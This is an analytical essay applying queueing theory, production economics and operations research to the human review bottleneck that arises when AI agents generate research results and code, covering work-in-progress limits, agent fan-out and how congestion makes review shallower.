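*Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) notes that more computation also does not necessarily allow a proportionally larger problem to be solved. If the work grows with the cube of a problem's size, 50 times the work allows a problem only 3.7 times as large.

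### When tasks can partly replace each other

So far every result has needed a fixed amount of review. Economists can relax this assumption with the CES production function, whose initials stand for constant elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use it to combine the tasks that go into a product:

output = (Σ task output^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

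The elasticity σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. As σ approaches 0, the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and the scarcest one determines output, as on a production line. As long as σ is below 1, every task is what Jones and Tonetti call a weak link, because output stays finite even with an unlimited supply of all the others.

Suppose machines take over a share β of equally important tasks and do them in no time, while people move to the remaining tasks. From their equations, output then rises by a factor of

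(1 / (1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's ceiling. If the people on the remaining tasks get no help from the others, the exponent is σ / (1 − σ) instead. With β at 80%, the group of ten has these ceilings:

| σ | Anyone can review | Two dedicated reviewers | Review time per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times | 1 (no gain) | 2 hours |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2 times | 1 hour |
| 0.5 | 25 times | 5 times | 24 minutes |

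The higher ceilings rest on the assumption that extra generation can make up for less review. At σ = 0.3, each unit of output gets half the original review time. For example, a reviewer might spend less time on an experiment because it has ten repeat runs. If a group requires 2 hours of human review for every result, σ is 0 and Amdahl's ceiling applies.

Jones and Tonetti use a baseline σ of 0.3, taken from studies of how well capital replaces labour in the wider economy, so it is weak evidence about research groups. They also note that a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The share would be expected to fall if σ is below 1, because a task that becomes abundant loses value relative to scarce ones.

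In their preliminary simulations of the American economy, automation speeds up growth, but slowly. If AI continues past patterns, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to individual research fields. He argues that how much AI can accelerate a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs (80% in the example), its productivity at them (50 times), and the strength of the bottlenecks (σ).

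### Bottlenecks in AI research

Limits on the overall speedup matter more if research output speeds up the next round of research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems could speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more staff or computing power. They list the inputs that might prevent this: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training models and for running AI researchers. Their model has no separate review stage, so a shortage of reviewers would fall under human labour. They expect human labour to become a bottleneck if AI agents can help with only some parts of research.

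One of their examples has the same form as Amdahl's law. Training a model requires two algorithms whose computing costs add up, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both take the same amount of resources at first and AI raises A₂ 50-fold, A rises by a factor of 1.96. However high A₂ goes, A can never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" because progress stalls unless AI starts to improve the other algorithm too. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less where checking takes many, such as in designing new model architectures.

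They also roughly estimate how close AI research is to accelerating by itself. In their model, this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. They put the actual rise at about 9% per point, by spreading a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic engineers reported over the 16 points gained since early 2025. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but also that the return per point has been rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the evidence for any one of the possible bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Arithmetic implies that there is a ceiling, but its height in AI research is still uncertain.

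### If AI speeds up review as well

The main objection to all these ceilings is that AI can review too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies Amdahl's law to the company's human code review, but it also describes an AI reviewer that reads proposed changes to the company's code. If AI takes over half of the 2 hours of review, the ceiling for shared staff rises from 5 to 10. If it takes over nine tenths, the ceiling rises to 50. Two dedicated reviewers would finish twice as many results as before in the first case and 10 times as many in the second. A forecast that treats today's 20% slow share as permanent will therefore be too low if AI reviewers are good enough to rely on.

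The speedup still has a ceiling, which now depends on the review work that people cannot or will not delegate. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Liang similarly argues that a perfect test can show people that an output is wrong without showing them what they should have asked for. He simulates tasks in which 30% of decisions are new to the AI agent. A more capable agent that also corrects most of its own mistakes cuts human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, of which 0.30 units go to stating what is wanted. Total human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task, but Liang acknowledges that he built this into the model, so the simulations illustrate his argument without testing it.

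People may also keep work that AI could do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI can do as well and as cheaply as people from research that it actually does, because regulation and slow adoption can keep people in their jobs. If a journal requires a human referee for every paper, the referee's hours stay in the slow share however good AI reviewers become.

AI reviewers can also create work. If someone spends 15 minutes reading the AI reviewer's comments on each result, on top of the 12 minutes of review that people still do, the ceiling falls from 50 to 22. *Managing Verification Debt* adds that more capable models help with checking but may also produce more interconnected material and take researchers into fields they know less well. Both effects can make human review take longer.

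The amount of work left for people will differ between fields. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts software with drug discovery and chip-making. Almost every stage of software development is digital, and AI can go through the whole cycle thousands of times, while testing drugs and chips needs physical processes. In those two fields, laboratory time may limit throughput even if review takes no human time.

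As review shrinks, other human work makes up more of the slow share. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of deciding which hypothesis to test, which people must still do. The group of ten originally spent 32 hours a week choosing questions for 36 results, or about 53 minutes per result. If every new result needs its own question and AI does not help find it, delegating nine tenths of review gives a ceiling of 10 instead of 50, and delegating all of it raises the ceiling only to 12.

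## Limits on unfinished work

With the 4-hour tool, the group of ten produces more than the 40 results a week it can review, so its backlog keeps growing. Suppose the researchers limit themselves to 60 results in progress. Once they reach 60, nobody starts a new result until another has finished review. They still finish about 40 a week, so by Little's law the average lead time stays at 60 / 40 = 1.5 weeks.

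Hopp and Spearman (2004), in *To Pull or Not to Pull*, define a pull production system as one that explicitly limits work in progress. A push system has no such limit and starts work according to a schedule or forecast. A script that launches thirty AI agents every midnight, however many results are waiting for review, is a push system.

A group could also limit how many results it starts each week, but Hopp and Spearman argue that this is harder to get right. The group can count its unfinished results, but it has to estimate its capacity. Suppose it believes it can review 40 results a week, but illness and meetings reduce that to 36. If it starts 40 a week, the backlog grows by 4 a week and reaches 208 after a year. If it instead limits unfinished results to 60, lead time rises from 1.5 weeks to 1.67 and stays there. The programmer Mario Zechner, whom Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog,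 advises developers to limit the code their AI tools write each day to what they can review. This rule limits the rate of new work, so it works only for developers who estimate their capacity correctly.

### Kanban, CONWIP and drum-buffer-rope

Taiichi Ohno began developing Toyota's production system in the 1940s. He took the idea for kanban, its method of controlling stock, from American supermarkets, which restock what customers have taken. In the factory, each container of parts carries a card. When the next station takes the container, the card goes back to the previous station, which may then make parts to fill one replacement container. A station without a free card stops, so the number of cards limits the stock between two stations.

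Software teams use a board with a column for each stage of work. DORA's *WIP limits*, a guide from a research programme on software delivery, explains that each column has a maximum number of cards. A group running AI agents might allow six cards under "agent working" and four under "awaiting review". If four results are already awaiting review when an agent finishes another, the new result stays in the first column, and no new run can take its place.

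Spearman, Woodruff and Hopp (1990) proposed CONWIP, short for "constant work in process", which sets a single limit on unfinished jobs for the whole line. A new job starts whenever a finished one leaves, and unfinished jobs may collect at any stage. Hopp and Spearman report that CONWIP achieves higher throughput than kanban because no station has to stop when the next one is full. A group with a limit of ten could hand out ten tokens. Each agent run would take one and keep it through any revisions, until a person accepts the result or rejects it for good.

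Goldratt's drum-buffer-rope method limits the work waiting at the bottleneck, measured in hours. The drum is the bottleneck's pace. The buffer is a reserve of waiting work that keeps the bottleneck busy if an earlier stage runs late. The rope is the rule for when to start new work so that it arrives one buffer ahead of its turn. If a researcher wants 2 hours of review in reserve and an agent takes 4 hours to produce a result, the agent starts 6 hours before the review is scheduled to begin.

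Drum-buffer-rope measures the buffer in hours of review, which matters when results differ in size. A proof that needs 10 hours of review takes up as much of the buffer as 20 results that need half an hour each. Kanban and CONWIP would normally count the proof as one item, which tempts people to submit fewer and larger results. However, drum-buffer-rope requires someone to estimate the review time before anyone has read the result.

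The evidence that these limits help comes mostly from factories, where their effect is hard to separate from that of other improvements. Hopp and Spearman, one of whom had worked with Moog, a maker of precision valves, report that its assembly lead time fell from 23 days to 6. But Moog streamlined its assembly work while introducing CONWIP. They also cite simulations from the 1980s in which kanban's benefits came mainly from better factory conditions. They reply that if kanban cards had made no difference, successful companies could have gone back to their old scheduling systems after improving their factories, and that this did not happen.

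### One researcher supervising several agents

To see how high the limit should be, suppose one researcher supervises N agents. Each agent runs for 4 hours, then waits until the researcher has spent half an hour reviewing its result, and starts again. The developers of Pi, an open-source AI coding tool, work in a similar way. Several agents investigate different bug reports at once, and a developer then goes through their findings one by one (Ronacher, 2026, *Building Pi With Pi*).

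If no agent has to wait, each completes a cycle in 4.5 hours, and N agents produce N / 4.5 results an hour. The researcher can review at most 2 an hour, so nine agents are enough. With twenty agents, throughput is still 2 an hour, but lead time rises from 4.5 hours to 20 / 2 = 10 hours by Little's law: 4 hours of running, 5.5 of waiting and half an hour of review.

These figures assume that run and review times never vary. Queueing theorists have studied the random version as the machine-repair problem, in which several machines break down from time to time and one person repairs them. The agents are the machines, and a finished run corresponds to a breakdown. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a chapter of course notes from Eindhoven University of Technology, gives the solution for exponentially distributed times. If r is the average run time divided by the average review time, here 8, the probability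 that all N agents are running and the researcher has nothing to review is

p = (rᴺ / N!) / (1 + r + r² / 2! + … + rᴺ / N!)

Throughput is then 2 × (1 − p) results an hour, and Little's law gives the lead time.

| Agents | Fixed times: results per hour | Fixed times: lead time | Random times: results per hour | Random times: lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.33 | 4.5 hours | 1.22 | 4.9 hours |
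| 9 | 2.00 | 4.5 hours | 1.65 | 5.4 hours |
| 12 | 2.00 | 6.0 hours | 1.90 | 6.3 hours |
| 15 | 2.00 | 7.5 hours | 1.98 | 7.6 hours |
| 20 | 2.00 | 10.0 hours | 2.00 | 10.0 hours |

With random times, nine agents yield only 1.65 results an hour. The researcher is idle 17% of the time because all nine are still running, and at other times several finish together and have to wait. A small buffer therefore helps. Going from nine agents to twelve raises throughput by 15% and adds 53 minutes to lead time. Going from fifteen to twenty raises throughput by less than 1% and adds almost two and a half hours to lead time.

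Making the agents' run times more predictable would not by itself raise throughput. The course notes show that the distribution of run times has no effect on throughput when review times are exponential, so nine agents that all ran for exactly 4 hours would still yield 1.65 results an hour. If run times were random but every review took exactly half an hour, they would yield 1.74. Sharing agents between researchers raises throughput by about as much. Two researchers who jointly supervise eighteen agents finish 3.50 results an hour, compared with 3.31 if each supervises nine.

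### Fan-out in robotics

Robotics researchers had already studied how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out and estimate it as

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

Neglect time is how long a robot remains effective without attention, and interaction effort is roughly how long a person spends on it before leaving it alone again. If an agent's neglect time is 4 hours and its interaction effort is half an hour, the fan-out is (4 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 9. When these times are fixed, nine agents take up all of the researcher's time.

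In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea in 2004 with groups of eight people who competed for prize money. Each person had 18 simulated robots to search a maze. On average, people kept 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around obstacles. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.1.

In the same experiments, when Olsen and Wood slowed one type of robot to a fifth of its top speed, fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4, but interaction effort per robot also rose by 39%. They attribute the extra effort to choosing which robot needs attention and remembering what it was doing. They also overestimated neglect time at first, because people stepped in when they saw trouble coming or did not trust a robot.

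The same effect would make too many agents reduce throughput. If each agent beyond nine adds one minute to every review, a review takes 41 minutes with twenty agents instead of 30. Throughput falls from 2 results an hour to 1.46, and lead time rises from 10 hours to 13.7.

*ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface that helps developers plan parallel agent runs and decide which run needs attention. In a controlled study with 16 participants, people who used it completed more tasks, ran more agents at once, and spent less effort tracking them. Some also felt less familiar with the code, which could make later reviews harder.

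### What a limit does and does not change

If review takes the same time in both cases, reducing the number of agents from twenty to twelve cuts lead time from 10 hours to 6.3 and lowers throughput by 5%. The researcher remembers the reasons for each task better when she reviews its result, and the code or data the result depends on has had less time to change.

The limit also reduces the number of results that depend on unchecked work. By Little's law, between the start of a result and the end of its review, agents start on average as many new results as there are in progress. If the agents all rely on the same wrong assumption and about twenty results are in progress, they start about twenty more before the researcher can discover the error in the first. A limit of twelve reduces that number to about twelve.

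A limit on unfinished work can also stop review delays from making the queue longer. Begeman (2026) points out in *The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero* that developers waiting for a review usually start something else, which then joins the same queue. Old changes also take more work to review, because the rest of the code has since changed and someone has to reconcile the two versions.

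But a limit on unfinished work adds no review capacity, except where it saves the effort of tracking too many agents. In the group of ten, producing 40 results takes 160 of the 288 hours reserved for production. The limit frees the other 128 hours, and throughput rises only if the group uses some of them for review.

A limit that is too low wastes review capacity. Going from nine agents to six reduces throughput by 26% and shortens lead time by only half an hour. LeSS's *Flow & Queueing Theory*, a guide to large-scale software development, warns that reducing work in progress does not guarantee a shorter average lead time, because software projects often do not meet the conditions for Little's law.

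If requests come from outside the laboratory, a limit may only make them wait before they are accepted instead of after. A laboratory that works on at most ten projects at a time can report a short lead time while other requests wait months to be started. The people waiting benefit only if the laboratory turns some requests down early or finishes more of them.

### Throttling in open-source projects

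Open-source software projects have less control over how much work people start, because anyone can propose a change, known as a pull request. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) reported in February that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests. Many such requests eventually cannot be merged because the code they were written for has changed.

Ronacher argues that when one stage becomes much faster, a project has to limit what comes in. He borrows two terms from computing: backpressure, which makes senders slow down when the receiver is full, and load shedding, which discards work the receiver can't handle. Pi sheds load by automatically closing pull requests from anyone its maintainers have not approved. It also takes what he calls vacations from open-source contributions.

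His May 2026 article on Pi reports that outsiders submitted 3,145 bug reports and pull requests over 90 days, and that the project automatically closed 2,504 of them. The closed submissions included 714 pull requests, of which maintainers eventually merged 60, or about 8%. This suggests that the filter saved maintainers a lot of reading. It does not show how many good changes they missed, since a closed request probably gets less attention than an open one.

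GitHub, the website that hosts these projects, has added similar controls. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes settings that restrict pull requests to a project's collaborators or turn them off entirely. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) describes a less drastic option, introduced in June, that lets maintainers limit how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once. Contributors who reach the limit must close a pull request or have one merged before opening another. Pull requests opened by their AI agents count towards the same limit.

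GitHub's cap on open pull requests applies CONWIP to each contributor separately. It does not limit the project's total, since a thousand people with two open requests each still produce a queue of 2,000. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that the cap makes contributors choose their best work before a maintainer looks at it. The article quotes maintainers who welcome the feature, including one who says it has made his team want to review pull requests again, but it gives no figures on review times or quality. A journal that limits how many papers an author may have under review would rely on the same reasoning. The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre, has used limits on its projects.

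### Options and commitments

GitHub's cap does not count drafts, so a contributor can keep fifty unfinished changes and ask for review of only the best two. The exemption suggests an objection to limits on AI agents. If generating a candidate uses almost no resources, a researcher may want hundreds of them and throw most away unread.

Suppose one candidate in ten is sound. A researcher who reviews 2 randomly chosen candidates an hour finds an average of 0.2 sound ones an hour. Suppose an automated test then passes every sound candidate and rejects nine in ten of the others. Of 100 candidates, 10 sound and 9 unsound ones pass, so a researcher who reviews only those finds about 1.05 sound ones an hour. To keep her busy, agents have to generate about 10.5 candidates an hour, which takes about 42 agents if each run lasts 4 hours and produces one candidate. A limit of 12 agents would prevent most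 of this gain.

The gain from a larger pool of candidates depends entirely on the test used to select from it. If the test did no better than chance, a thousand candidates would be worth no more to the researcher than ten. A biased test may be worse than chance, because it selects candidates whose errors it cannot detect.

The unread candidates are options. The researcher may review them, but nobody is waiting for her to do so and no other work depends on them. A result becomes a commitment when a colleague expects an answer or someone builds on it. Limits should apply to commitments. In the example, the 42 agents can keep running as long as the researcher controls how many candidates enter the review queue and freely deletes the rest. But if agents build new experiments on unchecked candidates, the pool becomes a queue of commitments that nobody decided to create.

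Begeman thinks a single change of 4,000 lines can make sense for a product without users, because the team may learn quickly whether an idea works and, if it doesn't, loses only code that was easy to generate. In a mature product, however, an error can affect millions of users. He also warns that teams that can generate code easily submit many cosmetic changes because they overlook the work of reviewing and maintaining them.

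### The cost of delay and the cost of spare capacity

Even for commitments, the best queue is rarely empty, because reviewers need a lot of spare time to clear it immediately. Don Reinertsen, a product development consultant, treats this as a trade-off. In a passage from his book, reprinted in Vator's *Studying History*, he gives the total cost of a stage as the cost of its capacity plus the cost of the delay it causes. Managers who do not see the queue notice only the cost of capacity, so they keep reviewers too busy.

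The single-reviewer queue with random arrivals and exponential review times gives a simple rule for the cheapest amount of spare capacity:

spare capacity = √(arrival rate × weekly cost of delaying one result / weekly cost of capacity to review one more result)

Suppose 18 results arrive each week and a 2-hour review costs $200 in salary.

| Cost of delaying one result by a week | Best spare capacity | Utilisation | Results waiting or under review |
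|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1.3 results a week | 93% | 13.4 |
| $200 | 4.2 results a week | 81% | 4.2 |
| $2,000 | 13.4 results a week | 57% | 1.3 |

At the best point in this model, spare capacity and delay cost the same, about $850 a week each in the middle row.

Hopp and Spearman argue more generally that a production system must absorb variability with stock, time or spare capacity. Toyota chose spare capacity. Other car plants generally ran three shifts a day, but Toyota ran two 10-hour shifts with 2-hour maintenance periods between them. Workers could use these periods to catch up, so Toyota could hold less stock. For a research group, idle AI agents cost less than idle reviewers, but leaving agents idle only allows a shorter queue, and quick reviews still require reviewers with time to spare.

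The cost of delay is the hardest of these numbers to obtain. According to Begeman, when Reinertsen asks members of the same team to estimate it for the same project, their answers often differ by a factor of 50. Because the rule contains a square root, a 50-fold difference changes the best spare capacity by a factor of seven. In the example, the best utilisation is 93% if the estimate is $20 a week and 65% if it is $1,000.

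## Why a long queue leads to shallower review

A reviewer whose queue is growing can always spend less time on each result. If reviewer hours are fixed and every result still gets reviewed, k times as many results leave 1/k as much time for each. For example, 40 reviewer hours a week allow 2 hours each for 20 results, but half an hour each for 80.

Hopp and Spearman named stock, time and spare capacity as the ways to absorb variability. *Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion*, which analyzes work where people decide how long to spend on a task, adds quality as a fourth, since a busy reviewer can skim.

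### How fast escaped errors multiply

Suppose 30% of results contain an error, and a reviewer catches errors at a rate of 2 per hour, so that each further minute of review has about a 3% chance of exposing an error that is still there. The chance that a result has an error after r hours of review is then

0.3 × e^(−2r)

With 40 reviewer hours a week, this gives:

| | 20 results a week | 80 results a week |
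|---|---|---|
| Review time per result | 2 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Share of errors that review misses | e⁻⁴ = 1.8% | e⁻¹ = 37% |
| Chance that a result has an escaped error | 0.3 × 1.8% = 0.55% | 0.3 × 37% = 11% |
| Escaped errors per week | 20 × 0.55% = 0.11 | 80 × 11% = 8.8 |
| Sound results per week | 14 | 56 |
| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 0.8% | 14% |

There are four times as many results, and each is 20 times as likely to contain an escaped error, so escaped errors rise 80-fold, from one every nine weeks to nearly nine a week. The number of sound results also quadruples, but people who use the results can't tell which ones are sound.

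Much smaller increases in output can also let more errors escape review. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, listed 33.5% more papers in its mathematics section in January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. If output grew by the same percentage from 20 results a week, each result would get 1.5 hours of review and escaped errors would rise 3.6-fold.

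The factor of 80 depends heavily on the assumed curve. Reviewers may catch errors more slowly than assumed, and some errors may be impossible to find by reading alone.

| Assumption | Escaped errors per week at 20 results | At 80 results | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate of 2 per hour | 0.11 | 8.8 | 80 times |
| Catch rate of 1 per hour | 0.81 | 14.6 | 18 times |
| Catch rate of 0.5 per hour | 2.2 | 18.7 | 8.5 times |
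| 2 per hour, but 1% of results have an error no review can find | 0.31 | 9.3 | 30 times |
| 2 per hour, but 5% of results have such an error | 1.1 | 11.4 | 10 times |

The increase is proportionally largest where the 2-hour review caught nearly every error, because few errors escaped to begin with. The number of errors that escape at 80 results a week varies much less, from about 9 to 19. The increase is at least fourfold as long as shorter reviews never catch a larger share of errors than longer ones, because there are four times as many results.

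An overloaded reviewer could also check some results fully and approve the rest unchecked. If the reviewer spent the full 2 hours on each of 20 results and approved the other 60 unchecked, they would miss about 18 errors a week, twice as many as if they spent half an hour on each of the 80. Under the assumed curve, a reviewer finds far more errors in the first half hour on a result than in the last, so spreading the time evenly is best when all results look equally risky.

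### When a draft is worth checking

Results usually don't look equally risky. A routine calculation is safer than a new method, and a vague citation or a missing step is a warning. Bartolucci and Vivo work out how a reviewer should divide scarce time when such signs are visible. Their rule uses four quantities:

- π is the probability that a draft contains an error, as the reviewer judges it after a quick look.
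- K is the cost of an escaped error.
- κ is the effectiveness of review, the catch rate in the example above.
- θ is the congestion cost of an hour of reviewer time, which is the cost of making everyone else in the queue wait longer.

The reviewer chooses the review time r that minimises the total cost

θ × r + K × π × e^(−κr)

The first term is the cost of the time and the second is the expected cost of an error that escapes. Another moment of review adds cost at a rate of θ per hour and reduces the expected loss at a rate of κ × K × π × e^(−κr). This saving is greatest at the start, when r is 0, and shrinks from then on. Review is therefore worth starting only if κ × K × π is greater than θ, which means

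π > θ / (κ × K)

The right-hand side is the checking threshold. Drafts below it go through unread. For the others, the reviewer stops when another moment would cost as much as it saves:

r = (1 / κ) × ln(κ × K × π / θ)

At that point the remaining risk, π × e^(−κr), equals θ / (κ × K), so the threshold is also the risk left in every reviewed draft. A higher threshold leaves more drafts unread and more errors in those that are reviewed.

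Bartolucci and Vivo calculate the threshold θ from the queue by finding how much the average wait grows when each draft takes slightly more human time, then multiplying by the arrival rate and the penalty for waiting. Under the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, θ is inversely proportional to the square of spare capacity if the arrival rate and the spread of task times stay the same. A team that goes from 80% to 90% utilisation halves its spare capacity, so θ quadruples.

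In their main example, drafts arrive at a constant rate, but riskier ones become more common. They report that the threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329. The table also gives some averages that follow from their equations.

| | Ordinary drafts | Riskier drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk of an error before review | 40% | 69% |
| Checking threshold | 10.6% | 32.9% |
| Average review time per draft | 32 minutes | 21 minutes |
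| Average rework per draft | 8 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Utilisation | 50% | 62% |
| Average wait | 45 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Drafts with an escaped error | 9% | 32% |

A draft with a 20% risk of being wrong gets 19 minutes of review in the ordinary mix and none in the riskier mix. A draft with a 50% risk gets 46 minutes in the ordinary mix and 13 in the riskier one. Reviewers spend a third less time on drafts that are more likely to be wrong, and rework takes more time than they save. Utilisation is only 62%, so this can happen well before a team is overloaded.

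The size of these effects depends on the chosen values. The rule also works only if the estimate of π is roughly right, and AI makes π harder to estimate. Bartolucci and Vivo note that AI changes familiar signs of quality, such as clear writing. If a fluent draft appears to carry a 5% risk but actually carries a 30% risk, it goes through unread even when the queue is fairly short. People who know the threshold can also prepare drafts that look just safe enough to skip review. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest checking some drafts at random in settings such as security review and fraud detection, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding review.

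### Diagnosis and customer service

*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models this trade-off with an agent who runs a series of imperfect tests on each customer while others wait. After each test, the agent updates the probability that the customer is of a certain type. The best policy is to keep testing while this probability lies within an interval, and under certain conditions the interval shrinks as congestion and the number of completed tests increase.

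For example, a reviewer with no other proofs waiting might check a proof until she is 95% sure either that it is right or that it is wrong, but settle for 80% when ten others are waiting. A long queue therefore leads reviewers to reject more sound results and accept more faulty ones.

Alizamir and colleagues also find that the agent should sometimes make a diagnosis that contradicts the test results. Suppose a reviewer trusts an author's work, but one quick check raises a doubt. She would look further if she had time, but when the queue is long it may be best to accept the paper anyway, because one imperfect check isn't enough to overturn a strong prior belief. The interval also shrinks when customers are harder to classify in advance, presumably because those waiting will need long examinations too. Similarly, in Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a riskier mix of drafts makes reviewers less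 thorough with each one.

*Quality–Speed Conundrum* (Anand, Pac and Veeraraghavan, 2011) models services that become more valuable the longer the provider spends with each customer. Customers choose by quality, price and waiting time. In this model, prices rise and providers slow down as more of them compete, whereas in traditional models competition makes providers faster.

This depends on the customers who wait being the ones who benefit from careful work. In research, authors wait for the review, but much of the benefit of a thorough review goes to readers who use the result later. An author choosing between two journals may well prefer the quicker, more lenient one. Competition for authors could then make reviews shallower, although Anand and colleagues would predict slower service if readers chose the journal.

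### Hidden backlogs and returning errors

Shorter reviews set off two feedback loops. In one, they hide the backlog, as when the group of ten halved its review time. Managers who see a short queue have no reason to hire reviewers or slow generation, so output keeps growing and reviews get shorter still. A reviewer who finishes everything by Friday has an empty queue, whether 20 or 80 results arrived that week. But at the old standard of 2 hours each, 80 results need 160 hours of review, and a reviewer working 40 hours falls 120 short. After ten weeks the shortfall is 1,200 hours, which a chart of waiting results doesn't show.

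Adding reviewers may not shorten the queue. *Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion* shows that extra capacity can increase congestion when workers choose how long to spend on each task. With a second reviewer, both may have time to read properly again, and the queue can then grow even though review has improved. The paper also finds that sharing one queue helps less when workers choose their task times than when those times are fixed. Queue length is therefore a poor measure of whether a group has enough reviewers, unless the group also records how long each review takes.

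In the other loop, escaped errors come back as work and refill the queue. Suppose an escaped error takes 20 hours to repair, and the reviewer with 40 hours a week has to repair it. With the original curve, the human time per result is as follows.

| Review time | Average rework | Total per result | Results that 40 hours can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 19 |
| 1.25 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.7 hours | 23 |
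| 1 hour | 0.8 hours | 1.8 hours | 22 |
| 0.5 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.7 hours | 15 |
| None | 6 hours | 6 hours | 7 |

Cutting review from 2 hours per result to 1.25 saves time overall, even after counting the repairs that shallower review leads to. If review is cut to half an hour, the repairs take more time than the cut saves. Handling 80 results a week would seem to take 40 hours but would take 217 with repairs included. The reviewer doesn't notice this at first because the repairs come later than the savings.

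Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar (2014), in *When to Use Speedup*, model this loop for services such as intensive care units, where patients who leave early may have to return. Staff work at a normal speed until the number of people needing care reaches a threshold. Above it they work faster, but a larger share of the people they discharge come back after a delay. As with results that reviewers send back to their authors, the average number of visits is 1 / (1 − p), where p is the chance that a visit leads to another. The staff time per new arrival is therefore

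time per visit / (1 − p)

If a normal review takes 2 hours and 10% of results come back, each new result takes 2 / 0.9 = 2.2 hours in total. A hurried review of 1 hour takes less time in total if 40% come back (1 / 0.6 = 1.7 hours), but more if 60% do (1 / 0.4 = 2.5 hours). The break-even point is about 55%. It is this high because the formula assumes that a returning result needs only another ordinary review. With 20-hour repairs, as in the table, hurrying takes more time overall at a far lower return rate.

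If hurrying increases the total work, the same group can settle into either a calm state or a hurried one. Suppose ten full-time reviewers receive 150 new results a week. At normal speed, 10% of results come back for another review, and an average of 8.3 reviewers are busy. When they hurry, 60% come back and 9.4 are busy. If the group hurries whenever nine or more results are waiting or under review, a calm group stays below the threshold. After a busy week, however, the group starts to hurry, and the returning results keep it above the threshold even when new results are back to 150 a week.

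In simulations, Chan and colleagues find that such a system switches between the two states at random. They also show that speeding up can make a stable system unstable, while in other cases a system is stable only if staff speed up. The outcome depends on how sharply the return rate rises when staff hurry. Bartolucci and Vivo's equations can also have several solutions, some with more congestion and a higher checking threshold than others. They report the least congested solution, and their model can't predict when a team would move to another.

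Slowing down long enough to clear the returning results would reduce the group's load, but a manager who has seen the group only when it is hurried might conclude that it has no time for careful reviews. Slowing down is also hard to try, because the queue gets longer before it gets shorter.

### Checking a few claims in a long document

The calculations so far treat every result as the same size. AI tools can also make each result longer, and a reviewer who has time for only a few checks then learns less from each pass. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model a reviewer who picks b of a document's n claims at random and passes the document if all b are correct. If f of the claims are false, the chance that the reviewer misses all of them is the number of ways to choose b claims from the n − f true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose b from all n:

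q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

By Bayes' rule, if a share p of all documents is free of errors, the probability that a document that passed is one of them is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

They call this the predictive value of a pass. In the next table, half of all documents are sound, the other half contain two false claims each, and the reviewer makes five checks.

| Claims in the document | Chance that a faulty document passes | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for a value of 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
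|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

Before the review, each document has a 50% chance of being sound. Passing five checks raises that to 82% for a document with 10 claims but only to 53% for one with 80. The share of documents that pass rises from 61% at 10 claims to 94% at 80, so a manager who takes the pass rate as a sign of quality would conclude that quality had improved. An author can produce this effect by adding true but unimportant claims around the false ones.

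To keep the predictive value constant, the number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the document. The total checking required is therefore roughly proportional to the number of documents times their length. If AI lets a group produce four times as many results, with write-ups twice as long, and total review time stays the same, each claim gets an eighth of the attention it used to get.

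Bańka and Chudziak also give a rule for when a pass justifies acceptance. If accepting a faulty document does L of harm and accepting a sound one does V of good, the predictive value must be at least L / (V + L). When the harm is four times the good, this threshold is 80%, and five checks are enough to reach it only for the shortest document in the table.

The effect is strongest when errors are rare. If the number of false claims grows with the length of the document, so that a fifth of all claims are false, five checks still give a value of 76% at 80 claims. An AI system that makes fewer mistakes per page can therefore make a brief review less informative, although its documents are also more likely to be sound. The table leaves out this benefit because it keeps the share of sound documents at half.

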